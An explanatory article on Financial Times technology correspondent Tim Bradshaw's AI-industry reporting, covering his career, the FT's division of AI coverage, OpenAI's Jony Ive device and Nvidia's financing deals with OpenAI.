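# Tim Bradshaw's Financial Times reporting on the AI industry

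## Tim Bradshaw's career and his place in the FT's AI coverage

Tim Bradshaw has been global technology correspondent at the Financial Times (FT) since 2018. His work on artificial intelligence includes reporting on the device OpenAI has planned with the designer Jony Ive, and on a proposal by the chipmaker Nvidia to invest $100bn in OpenAI. He has also written about European start-ups. He is not the FT's AI editor, and several of his colleagues cover AI full time, so anyone using his work as evidence about the industry or his views on it has to check first which stories are his.

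### Career and beat

Bradshaw began at the magazine Information Age, where he spent nearly three years writing monthly features on corporate security, communications over internet networks, and software that companies rent instead of own, according to Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism. He then covered technology and telecoms companies for Investors Chronicle, a magazine for private investors. Both magazines wrote for buyers, of computer systems or of shares, so the work may have taught him more about who pays for a technology than about how it works.

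He joined the FT in April 2008 as digital media correspondent. Twitter and Facebook had big audiences but little revenue, and he reported on their first efforts to make money. He also covered new European start-ups such as Spotify. In 2012 he moved to San Francisco as the FT's lead reporter on Apple, where he also covered Uber, Airbnb, self-driving cars and virtual reality. Ive led design at Apple in those years, so Bradshaw had written about Ive's employer long before OpenAI had any plans for hardware.

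Bradshaw returned to London in 2018 as part of a larger reorganisation. The FT was setting up its first "vertical" team, a group of reporters and editors across all the paper's offices who work on one subject, in this case technology. In the announcement, which the trade magazine InPublishing carried as *FT boosts global technology coverage with new editorial team*, the FT gave Bradshaw "the big stories from Silicon Valley to Europe to Asia". He had previously been US technology correspondent, according to ResponseSource's *Financial Times boosts global technology coverage*.

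Bradshaw's 2025 speaker biography for SXSW London, a festival of technology, music and film, is more specific than "big stories". *Tim Bradshaw* describes his coverage as running "from chips and AI infrastructure to video games and regulation", and adds that he contributes to the FT's podcasts and comment pages. It mentions AI only as infrastructure, the physical plant behind the models, and leaves out AI safety and the companies that train the models. Speaker biographies are promotional, so this one is not a strict definition of his beat. His OpenAI stories show that he does cover those companies when a story about hardware leads him to one.

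His title seems not to have changed since. Web Summit's *Tim Bradshaw*, from 2024, lists him as global technology correspondent, and SXSW London's speaker list for 1–6 June 2026 includes a "TB" who is "Global Tech Correspondent" at the FT. London Tech Week's *Tim Bradshaw*, from the same month, instead lists him as "Technology & Business Reporter", but its biography repeats the 2025 text word for word, so the organisers most likely chose a looser description of his existing job.

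A few terms recur in stories about AI infrastructure. An AI lab is a business, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models and sells products. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity a lab needs to train and run its models. Companies often state it as the electrical power the equipment can draw, in gigawatts. Circular financing means a supplier funds a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. If a chipmaker puts $1bn into a lab and the lab spends that $1bn on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker records $1bn of sales that it funded itself.

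### Who covers AI at the FT

In its 2018 plan, the FT assigned AI to Madhumita Murgia, then its European technology correspondent, rather than to Bradshaw. Murgia was also to cover innovation and the effect of technology on society. Richard Waters led the reporters who covered Silicon Valley. Kathrin Hille, in Taiwan, covered supply chains, so the chip industry was also split between reporters.

In February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the FT made Murgia its first AI editor (Tobitt, 2023, *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*). "Editor" here is a senior writer's title. According to Roush's *FT appoints Murgia as its artificial intelligence editor*, she would be the lead correspondent on AI and write about the business, companies, policy and science behind it. She would also help the technology news editor, Murad Ahmed, develop the coverage, advise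 reporters who encountered AI on their own beats, and work closely with the San Francisco bureau. That remit covers nearly everything a reader might mean by "the FT on AI". She still held the title in 2026, according to *Madhumita Murgia*, HumanX's speaker biography for its April conference that year.

The FT has since added more reporters. Cristina Criddle is an AI correspondent in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. HubSpot's *Cristina Criddle* lists her subject as artificial intelligence. Melissa Heikkilä joined from MIT Technology Review in January 2025 as another AI correspondent, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent*. Hannah Murphy, also in San Francisco, leads the paper's reporting on Meta and X, according to HumanX's *Hannah Murphy*. Her beat overlaps with AI because Meta trains its own models and X's owner,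 Elon Musk, founded the AI lab xAI.

A 2026 podcast series gives some idea of how the FT divides its AI coverage. In the "AI Labs" season of *FT Tech Tonic*, Ahmed interviewed FT colleagues about one leading lab at a time. Murgia and Stephen Morris, the San Francisco bureau chief, discussed Google DeepMind, Murphy and Morris discussed xAI, and Criddle and Murphy discussed Meta. In the 6 May episode on Anthropic (Financial Times, *AI Labs*, 2026), Ahmed spoke to Criddle and John Thornhill, the innovation editor. Bradshaw is in none of these pairings, but the producers of an earlier season on the chip industry gave him "special thanks" in the credits. Podcast guests are only a rough guide to who covers what, because availability and a good voice also matter, and the thanks could be for many kinds of help. Still, both fit the 2025 biography, which suggests that Bradshaw covers chips while mainly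 other reporters cover the labs.

An FT story about an AI lab is therefore not necessarily Bradshaw's. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back within days. The FT covered the crisis at length, but only the bylines show which of those articles, if any, Bradshaw wrote. News agencies and websites that summarise an FT scoop tend to write "the Financial Times reported" and leave out the reporters' names, so a second-hand account is good evidence of what the FT published but not of who wrote it.

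### What an article can show about its writer

After confirming the byline, the next step is to check what sort of article it is. The FT is not a member of the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a British press regulator, and has its own complaints commissioner instead, but it follows IPSO's Editors' Code. Under the current code (IPSO, 2026), newspapers may campaign and take sides but must "distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact". So the FT labels its opinion pieces and expects news reporters to keep their own opinions out of their articles.

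That makes a news report weak evidence of what its writer believes. A reporter uses some judgement in deciding whom to call and which fact goes first, but even those choices are only partly the reporter's. Under the 2018 arrangements, a London editing team commissions and edits all the technology coverage, and at most newspapers an editor writes the headline. A gloomy news story about AI spending under Bradshaw's name shows that he found gloomy facts and that the FT thought them worth printing, but not that he expects a crash. Similarly, when a reporter quotes people who fear for AI safety, the reporter does not necessarily share their fears.

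The opinions Bradshaw's interviewees express are their own. For instance, London Tech Week scheduled him for a conversation on 9 June 2026 with Tom Hale, the chief executive of Oura, which makes health-tracking rings. If Hale was optimistic about the future of wearable devices, that doesn't show that Bradshaw was. Readers can learn which questions Bradshaw thought worth asking, and perhaps where he pressed for a better answer, though interviews on a conference stage are friendlier than interviews for print.

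Analysis pieces are more revealing because the FT lets reporters explain in them why something happened or how much it matters, sometimes without attribution. If Bradshaw writes in one that a deal leaves a company exposed, without adding "analysts say", he is vouching for that judgement himself. As a rough test, whatever remains after crossing out every quotation and every "according to" is the writer's, or at least the writer's and the editor's. The wording is very probably a person's too, because the Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) bars journalists, by default, from using generative AI to write article text.

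The best evidence of his views would be a signed comment piece, which is meant to give the writer's opinion. Even then, a columnist is making one argument on one day and may later change their mind. Podcasts are harder to judge as evidence. Reporters talk more freely on them than in print, but the host has usually asked what the paper found out, and an offhand remark deserves less weight than a sentence that someone drafted and revised.

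### Joint bylines and unnamed sources

FT stories about big technology deals often have several names at the top. A joint byline shows that each of these people worked on the story, but not what each of them did. One reporter may have had the tip and written the whole text while another made a single call to confirm a figure, and the order of the names is no reliable guide. If Bradshaw and Criddle shared a byline on a story about OpenAI's hardware, it would be a mistake to credit either of them with a particular source or phrase on that basis, though she may well have known people inside the lab and he may well have known people among the device makers. Similarly, reporters who write an analysis together all put their names to its judgements, but each of them would not necessarily have written the same thing alone.

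The FT often describes its unnamed sources as "people familiar with the matter". Much of what the public knows about unfinished deals comes from them, because bankers and employees who talk about negotiations can lose their jobs for it. Under the FT's code, reporters should name their sources where they can, and describe the others as precisely as they can without exposing them. The code also generally requires at least two sources for a story that contains "contentious allegations", and the editor in charge that day must approve any exception before publication. In an older article in Press Gazette, a magazine about the British press, an FT spokeswoman added that reporters must put allegations to the company concerned and print its answer, "even when it's no comment".

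These rules make outright invention unlikely, but they leave other problems. Suppose the FT reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that an AI lab is in talks to rent a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Two sources are better than one, but if both sat in the same meeting or read the same memo, the story in effect has a single origin. Citing only one person would not necessarily have broken the rule either, since a plan to rent data centres is hardly an allegation. The sources may also have their own motives. A person on the landlord's side gains if rival customers hear that capacity is running short, and a person at the lab may want investors to hear how fast it is growing. "Familiar with the matter" covers both of them, so a more exact description, such as "a person close to the lab's board", is worth noticing when the FT provides one.

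A report that a lab is in talks is hard to prove wrong. Talks often fail, so the report may have been accurate when it appeared even if the lab signs nothing. If the lab signs for half the reported capacity, the sources may have been mistaken, or the terms may have changed after they spoke. A company's "no comment" neither confirms nor refutes the report. Stock-exchange filings, signed contracts and company announcements later provide firmer checks, and they are best compared with the exact words of the original story, including its "could" and "up to".

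The Financial Times code also has rules on journalists' investments, which matter for a reporter whose stories can move share prices. Journalists who know that they stand to gain or lose much from a share's performance, directly or through a spouse or civil partner, must tell a senior editor before they write about it. They also may not trade in shares they have recently written about or expect to write about soon. Outsiders have to trust that journalists comply, because only senior editors, the complaints commissioner and the panel that oversees the commissioner can see the FT's full register of journalists' investments.

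## OpenAI's device with Jony Ive

In May 2025 OpenAI bought io, a hardware start-up that Jony Ive had founded, for $6.5bn. OpenAI had no record in hardware, and *OpenAI's hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive* (Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025) described the deal as an attempt to create the next iPhone. Ive did not become an employee. According to *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026), the io staff joined OpenAI, while he leads the design through his own firm, LoveFrom.

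Five months after the purchase, Bradshaw and three FT colleagues reported that the project had technical problems that could delay its first product. By late November 2026, OpenAI had not shown the product publicly, but enough information had come out to check much of their report.

### Earlier reports on the project

Bradshaw had first written about the project two years earlier, in September 2023, when the FT reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks with Ive and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, to build the "iPhone of artificial intelligence". *OpenAI, Jony Ive in talks to raise $1 billion from SoftBank* (Ghosh, 2023) said SoftBank would invest more than $1bn. *Is Jony Ive still designing an AI device with Sam Altman?* (2023), a post from that November, credits the FT report to Matthew Garrahan, Tim Bradshaw, Madhumita Murgia and Kana Inagaki.

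Altman and Ive confirmed the collaboration when OpenAI announced the io purchase. They said they had been working together for about two years, which puts the start in 2023. It is less clear whether SoftBank ever funded the venture, but the report had described only talks.

The Wall Street Journal first reported most of the basic facts about the product, after reviewing a call in which Altman described it to OpenAI's staff on the day of the purchase. The device would be pocket-sized, screenless and aware of its owner's surroundings, according to MacRumors' *Details Leak About Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Set for 2026 Release* (2025). It could also sit on a desk beside a laptop and a phone. Altman wanted to ship it by late 2026 and to reach 100 million units faster than any company had done with a new product. Quartz, summarising the same Journal story, added that Altman promised a "family of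 devices" and ruled out a phone or smart glasses. These reports are good evidence of what Altman told employees, but his forecasts deserve less trust, because a chief executive who has just spent $6.5bn is unlikely to give staff cautious ones.

iyO, a start-up developing a computer worn in the ear, then sued over the similar name "io". In court, members of the io team said that their first product was neither a wearable nor an in-ear device and would not ship before 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI court filings just revealed new details on AI device*.

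### The October 2025 report

Bradshaw wrote the FT's story, published in early October 2025, with Cristina Criddle, Michael Acton and Ryan McMorrow. Siegler's *OpenAI's Digital Assistant Device* quotes it at length, including its descriptions of the unnamed sources, which show that some details came from several people and others from only one.

| Detail | Whom the FT cited | Had the Journal reported it? |
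|---|---|---|
| Palm-sized, no screen, responds to sights and sounds around it | Nobody; stated as fact | Yes, in outline |
| Sits on a desk or table but is portable | Nobody; stated as fact | Yes |
| Has a camera, microphone and speaker | "Multiple people familiar with the plans" | No |
| May have several cameras | One person | No |
| "Always on", with no trigger word | One person | No |
| Voice and mannerisms hard to settle | Two people familiar with the project | No |
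| Not enough compute | One person close to Ive | No |
| Problems could delay the release | People familiar with the plans | No; it had reported the late-2026 target |

The FT credited some of the specifications to the Journal. The FT mainly added the list of problems, along with a clearer idea of what the product was for. OpenAI and Ive wanted to improve on smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo, which people mostly use to play music and set kitchen timers.

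The story also said that OpenAI was working with Luxshare, a Chinese contract manufacturer, though final assembly might happen outside China, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new AI device reportedly faces technical hurdles*. OpenAI and LoveFrom declined to comment. One source told the FT that the technical difficulties were normal at this stage. heise's *OpenAI and Jony Ive* includes this remark, but readers could easily miss it under a headline about "technical issues".

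### Personality, privacy and compute

The "personality" problem follows from the device's design. An Echo responds when its owner says "Alexa". Without a trigger word, the software has to detect whether a remark is meant for the device and then whether the owner would welcome an answer. It also has to stop in time. The FT noted that ChatGPT already had trouble ending conversations at the right point, which is a bigger problem in speech because a listener can't skim a long answer.

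One person briefed on the plans said the aim was "a friend who's a computer who isn't your weird AI girlfriend". That description gives engineers little to test. They can measure battery life, but they probably have to try prototypes in people's homes over time to learn whether a voice is friendly without being clingy. OpenAI could launch early and fix the assistant's manner later with software updates, but that is risky. Humane, a start-up with several former Apple staff, released a clip-on AI assistant in 2024 that reviewers criticised as slow and prone to overheating. HP bought the company a year later and shut the product down.

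Privacy is harder to fix after launch. An always-on camera and microphone would record visitors and children as well as the person who chose to buy the device. The Decoder pointed out that Meta's AI glasses at least light up when recording, and people had already criticised Friend, a pendant that records continuously. Some possible remedies are physical, such as a recording light, a camera shutter, or a chip powerful enough to process video without sending it to OpenAI. These have to be in the design before a factory tools up, so a late decision could mean redesigning the hardware. Rules on how long OpenAI keeps recordings could be set much closer to launch.

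The compute problem is about both capacity and money. OpenAI's models run mostly in data centres, and a device that is always on could use them far more than a person typing does. An owner might ask ChatGPT ten questions a day, but a device that checked once a minute, for 16 waking hours, whether it had something useful to add would run a model 960 times. A small model inside the device could do much of that checking, which might narrow the gap a lot, but Altman was talking about 100 million units. OpenAI would also keep paying for the computing long after the customer bought the device.

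The person close to Ive said that Amazon and Google had the compute for their home assistants, while OpenAI was "struggling to get enough compute for ChatGPT, let alone an AI device". They also called compute a huge factor in "the delay", suggesting that there already was one. The reporters wrote only that the problems "could delay" the release, which was safer with a single source.

Doing more processing on the device would ease both the privacy and the compute problems. Tony Fadell, who worked with Ive at Apple and helped create the iPhone, expects OpenAI to want this, according to *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* (Edwards, 2026). But a more powerful chip costs more and drains the battery faster.

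### What happened to the launch date

Altman and Ive appeared on stage together at OpenAI's developer conference the same week, but neither addressed the FT story directly. Altman said that "hardware is hard" and that "it will take a while", which is consistent with the report but could be said of almost any device in development. Ive described a different difficulty. *Legendary Apple designer Jony Ive wants to fix our relationship* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him as saying that his team had 15 to 20 "really compelling" product ideas and that "the challenge is to focus". An unsettled product line could also delay a launch, and the FT did not include it among the three problems it reported.

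In January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He would not promise that it would go on sale by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI told the court in the iyO case that the device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027, and that it had no packaging or marketing materials yet, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026).

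OpenAI had some reason to make the launch sound distant, since an unreleased product does little immediate harm to a rival's trademark. In April, Judge Trina Thompson asked why OpenAI had promised not to use the io name and then tried to postpone a hearing until January 2027, about a month before the possible launch. She called this a "red flag", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's 'io' Move Is 'Red Flag' in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026). But other reports support the date in the filing. The Information, a technology news site, reported in February that the device would come out in early 2027, and Bloomberg later also gave 2027.

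The FT was right that the release could slip, but the reasons it gave are still unconfirmed because none of this evidence shows why the date moved. The known delay is short, from the end of 2026 to at least the end of February 2027. If it gets no longer, the source who called the difficulties normal will also have been right.

### What the device turned out to be

The 2026 accounts describe something close to the FT's device. The Information reported that the first product would be a smart speaker with a camera, and that it would learn about its users and their surroundings (summarized in MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026)). In July Bloomberg reported that it would have a rechargeable battery, so owners could carry it from room to room. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, people inside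 OpenAI call it a computer built for AI, not a speaker. By August Bloomberg had reported that it would be a metal doughnut the size of a hockey puck and sell for $300 to $400, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026).

A hockey puck is about 7.6cm across, so the FT's "palm-sized" looks right and its "roughly the size of a smartphone" slightly less accurate. The reports that the device would sit on a desk and resemble Amazon's Echo have held up better than Altman's suggestion to staff that it could go in a pocket. But Bloomberg and The Information also relied on unnamed sources, who may include some of the FT's.

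It is too early to judge the "always on" claim, which came from one person. TechSpot's summary mentions lights that come on when the speaker is listening. This may mean the speaker isn't always listening, or the lights may only show that it is about to answer. The related "memory" idea has more support, since Bloomberg's sources said the device would draw on personal information such as emails.

Personality has become the main selling point. According to *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Bloomberg's sources described mechanical parts that move on their own to give users "a sense that it is alive". The FT's source had wanted something "accessible but not intrusive", and a speaker that moves by itself is a bold way to attempt that. No outside reviewer has yet been able to test whether it works in a home.

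A person familiar with the plans told Forlini and Herrera in July that OpenAI had finalised the first device's design. If so, the team has presumably made the hardware choices that affect privacy, but nobody outside knows what it chose, and the reporters still counted privacy among the main challenges. OpenAI's data-centre deals may have eased its shortage of compute, but outsiders know even less about how much capacity it will set aside for a speaker.

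In July 2026, OpenAI started shipping Codex Micro, a $230 keypad for programmers that it built with the keyboard maker Work Louder. The keypad was not part of the io project and has no bearing on the FT's report. Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a "family of devices" was "coming soon" but gave no date, according to *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026).

### Apple's lawsuit

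The FT's 2025 story also reported that OpenAI gained more than 20 former Apple hardware employees by buying io, then recruited at least a dozen more device experts from Apple, according to iClarified's *OpenAI and Jony Ive Struggle With Technical Issues on Secretive AI Device* (2025). Apple sued in July 2026 and said in its complaint that more than 400 of its former employees worked at OpenAI. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't contradict the FT's.

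Apple accuses OpenAI of using former employees to obtain trade secrets about unreleased products, manufacturing and suppliers. For example, it alleges that OpenAI asked job candidates about secret projects and misled an Apple manufacturing partner into performing a confidential metal-finishing technique. The defendants include OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, but not Ive. OpenAI denies the claims and argues that Apple is trying to stop people from leaving for a competitor.

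Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues, according to Reuters' *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). World IP Review's *Apple presses court to probe OpenAI's mystery hardware* (2026) reports that Apple also wanted an early look at the device, arguing that secrets might be impossible to recover once they were in a commercial product.

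At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, but called Apple's proposed inspection of devices a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Hours earlier, OpenAI had accused a former employee who returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and showing OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. OpenAI also agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026).

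An order not to use Apple's secrets would do OpenAI little harm if, as it maintains, it has none, but could do considerable harm if some are already in the design. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, told Forlini and Herrera that OpenAI might have to redo engineering work or replace a supplier, but that the suit was more likely to delay the project than end it. The lawsuit can't have caused the move to 2027, because OpenAI gave that date to the court in the iyO case five months before Apple sued. If the launch slips again, though, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the cause was one of the problems the FT reported or the dispute with Apple.

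## Nvidia's proposed $100bn investment in OpenAI and the spending on AI chips

OpenAI was short of compute for both ChatGPT and its planned device. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, proposed to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI to help it pay for more compute. OpenAI would fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Bradshaw, George Hammond and Stephen Morris examined the deal's uncertainties and circular structure in an FT analysis that month.

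The companies dropped the plan within five months. Nvidia has since supported OpenAI in other ways, and investors still want to know how much of the demand for Nvidia's chips depends on Nvidia's own money.

### The terms of the plan

Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, a statement of planned terms that usually doesn't bind either side. According to OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would deploy "at least" 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as each gigawatt came into use. The full investment would average $10bn per gigawatt if OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, and the companies gave no date for the last.

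*Nvidia to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI* (2025), an FT news report carried without a byline by The Irish Times, said that 10 gigawatts would take 4mn to 5mn chips. Nvidia estimated the total cost at up to $400bn. But *More questions than answers in Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal* (Nellis, 2025) reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors a month earlier that a gigawatt cost about $50bn. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would cost about $500bn, which exceeds Nvidia's upper estimate by as much as the whole proposed investment. On either estimate, most of the money had to come from elsewhere, and OpenAI had not explained where.

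Reports also differed on when Nvidia would start paying. The FT reported that the first $10bn would follow the deployment of the first gigawatt. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that it would come once the companies had a definitive agreement for OpenAI to buy Nvidia's systems, according to RTÉ's *Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI*. The timing matters because builders and equipment suppliers expect payment before a data centre opens. If Nvidia paid only after the first site opened, OpenAI could use the money to repay loans or start on the next site, but someone else would have to finance the first.

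### Following one $10bn instalment

Huang's cost estimates make it possible to trace a single instalment, assuming that OpenAI has the money in time to build with it:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10bn in cash and receives non-voting shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $500bn, they amount to about 2% of the company.
2. OpenAI sets out to build a gigawatt of capacity for $50bn. It has Nvidia's $10bn and has to find the other $40bn from lenders, other investors, partners or its own revenue.
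3. About $35bn of the $50bn goes to Nvidia for chips and related equipment. The rest pays for things like land, buildings and power.
4. Nvidia records $35bn of sales. It has recovered its $10bn, taken in another $25bn, and still owns the shares.

Nvidia has to pay to make the chips. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%. If that margin applies here, the equipment costs Nvidia just under $9bn, leaving it with about $16bn more cash after buying the shares.

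At most $10bn of the $35bn in sales, or 29%, would be Nvidia's own money coming back. If OpenAI spread the instalment evenly over the whole project, the figure would be $7bn, or 20%. Michael Cusumano, a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management, told the FT that the arrangement was "kind of a wash", since Nvidia would invest $100bn and OpenAI would buy $100bn or more of its chips. The deal looks much better for Nvidia on Huang's numbers, because ten gigawatts would bring in $350bn. New Street Research, an investment research firm, also estimated that each $10bn Nvidia invested would produce $35bn of chip purchases or lease payments, according to *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025).

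Leasing would change the third step. OpenAI would pay for the chips over several years, while Nvidia would still own them and bear the loss in value as they aged. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could be left with chips that nobody wanted.

### Inflated demand or scarce compute

Nvidia responded to the charge that it was buying its own products by telling the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI would not use the investment for "direct purchases" of them, according to Axios' *Nvidia's $100B OpenAI investment fuels AI bubble fears*. But a person close to OpenAI told Reuters that OpenAI could use the cash to buy Nvidia's chips, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement.

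Even if Nvidia's statement was accurate, its investment could still have helped pay for its own chips. If OpenAI spent the $10bn only on land and power, it would have $10bn more of its borrowed money available for chips, and Nvidia's sales would be the same. The word "direct" also excludes purchases made through other companies. *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that OpenAI was getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. A payment to Oracle that led Oracle to order more chips would therefore not be a direct purchase.

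Critics worry about such deals because investors use Nvidia's sales to gauge demand for AI. If some of those sales happen only because Nvidia funded the buyer, the figures overstate what customers would buy with their own money. In the dotcom boom, Nortel, Lucent and Cisco similarly lent telecoms companies money to buy equipment from them. Just before the crash, the five largest suppliers had provided financing worth more than 123% of their combined earnings, as Kahn recounts. The customers had installed far more cable and switching equipment than anyone needed, and many went bust, leaving the suppliers with bad debts.

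Nvidia's backing can also raise demand by making loans cheaper. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities, one of the Wall Street analysts most pessimistic about Nvidia, called the deal "bubble-like" and compared it to parents co-signing a first mortgage. Start-ups building data centres had paid up to 15% interest, compared with 6% to 9% for a large, established company. If OpenAI borrowed the remaining $40bn for one gigawatt, the lower rates would save it $2.4bn to $3.6bn a year, which over four years is about as much as Nvidia's $10bn instalment.

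The counterargument is that OpenAI needed the capacity. When it announced the plan, it had more than 700 million weekly users and was already struggling to serve them, whereas the telecoms companies had built for traffic that didn't yet exist. Nvidia could also afford the investment, since analysts expected it to generate roughly $100bn in free cash flow that financial year. Max Kettner, a strategist at HSBC, told Axios that circular investing was "the nature of business" and that Nvidia could simply stop if things went too far.

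OpenAI really was short of compute, but that doesn't prove that users will ever pay enough to cover $50bn per gigawatt. OpenAI was losing money, and a service sold below cost attracts more use than it would at full price. Kettner's point is more reassuring for Nvidia than for anyone else. If Nvidia stopped funding its customers, they would have to cut their orders or find other backers, probably just as lenders were becoming nervous too.

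The Financial Times opinion column *OpenAI is upping the ante massively* addressed the risk to lenders. It said that OpenAI's broad agreements covered about $1tn of capital spending, and that it was still unclear who would be "on the hook" for data centres built in the hope of continued growth.

### From $100bn to $30bn

In the announcement, the companies said they looked forward to settling the details "in the coming weeks". On 2 December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." A stock-exchange filing also included a warning that Nvidia might not complete the investment. Kress added that the company's forecast of about $500bn in demand for its two latest chip systems didn't include the new OpenAI deal, as Roytburg reported. Nvidia's shares had nevertheless risen about 4% on the day of the announcement.

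Hammond, one of Bradshaw's co-authors on the September analysis, reported early in 2026 that the agreement had "yet to be sealed" and that a new investment might change its terms. Siegler's *NVIDIA and the Case of the Missing $100B OpenAI Investment* quotes that report and one from The Wall Street Journal, whose sources said the plan had stalled. They also said Huang had privately criticised OpenAI's lack of business discipline and worried about the competition it faced from Google and Anthropic. Huang called reports of his unhappiness "nonsense".

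He also said the $100bn was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'*). That is literally correct, because the announcement used the words "intends" and "up to". But in September he had called the project the biggest in the history of AI infrastructure, and many headlines had treated the deal as done.

In February the FT reported that the companies had abandoned the $100bn plan and that Nvidia would instead put $30bn into OpenAI's next funding round, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). The smaller investment would give OpenAI the equivalent of three instalments before the first gigawatt was due.

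Huang said in March that investing the full $100bn was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). OpenAI's plan can only be part of the explanation, since Nvidia also buys shares in listed companies and had agreed to invest $5bn in Intel. The Journal's account of Huang's doubts would explain more, but it relies on unnamed sources and he disputes it.

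Bradshaw and his co-authors were therefore right to focus on the uncertainty. The circularity is harder to check against events, because the arrangement they examined never started.

### The Ohio guarantee

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was considering a $250bn guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio and a separate deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350bn of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning, and the price of insuring its bonds against default jumped, according to Axios.

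The guarantee that Nvidia signed on 17 August was much smaller, at up to $105bn. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) describes the $105bn as a limit on Nvidia's payment obligations, although a photo caption in the same article calls it a "$105 billion investment". A guarantee is a promise to pay if someone else doesn't, so Nvidia may never spend any of that money.

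SoftBank-owned SB Energy will build the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to NVIDIA (2026). If OpenAI defaults on the lease, Nvidia must cover the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the owner can recover by selling the site or finding another tenant, according to Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. As an invented example, if the guaranteed value were $80bn and the owner recovered $50bn, Nvidia would owe $30bn. The $105bn limit applies to this and all related guarantees combined, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*.

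| Arrangement | Amount | When Nvidia pays | What Nvidia gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 plan, since dropped | Up to $100bn | As OpenAI deployed each gigawatt | Shares in OpenAI |
| Investment in OpenAI, early 2026 | $30bn | As part of a funding round | Shares in OpenAI |
| Ohio guarantee, August 2026 | Up to $105bn | Only if OpenAI defaults | A site that uses only Nvidia's AI systems |
| Investment in SB Energy, August 2026 | $1.5bn | At the start | Shares in SB Energy |

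Huang denied that the Ohio deal was circular financing. He has a point about the guarantee, because Nvidia pays nothing under it if OpenAI pays its rent. But the guarantee helps SB Energy to borrow, and Nvidia is the site's exclusive supplier, so Nvidia is still using its credit to help create demand for its chips. Huang said that the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring Nvidia as much as $200bn in revenue.

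Three months before the Ohio announcement, Nvidia had told the FT that its investments were "not conditioned on exclusivity", according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang bankrolls AI boom with $90bn deal spree*. In Ohio, it announced an exclusive supply arrangement and an investment in the site's owner in the same press release. Nvidia could reply that the exclusivity comes with the guarantee and not with the shares, but the distinction would matter little to a rival chipmaker hoping to sell to the site.

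The guarantee also means Nvidia must pay if the project fails, whereas under the 2025 plan it would have paid as the project succeeded, one gigawatt at a time. OpenAI is most likely to default in a general AI slump, when few other tenants would want a huge data centre and Nvidia's chip sales would be falling too. The $105bn limit, less than half of what Nvidia had reportedly considered in July, reduces this risk.

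OpenAI and SoftBank both own part of SB Energy, which is OpenAI's landlord. SoftBank has also committed nearly $65bn to OpenAI, according to The Washington Post's *Nvidia's $1 trillion deals revive fear of AI circular financing*, and took out a $40bn loan to finance that investment. If OpenAI ran into trouble, SoftBank could lose money both as a shareholder in OpenAI and as a part-owner of its landlord.

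### Chip executives on how long the spending will last

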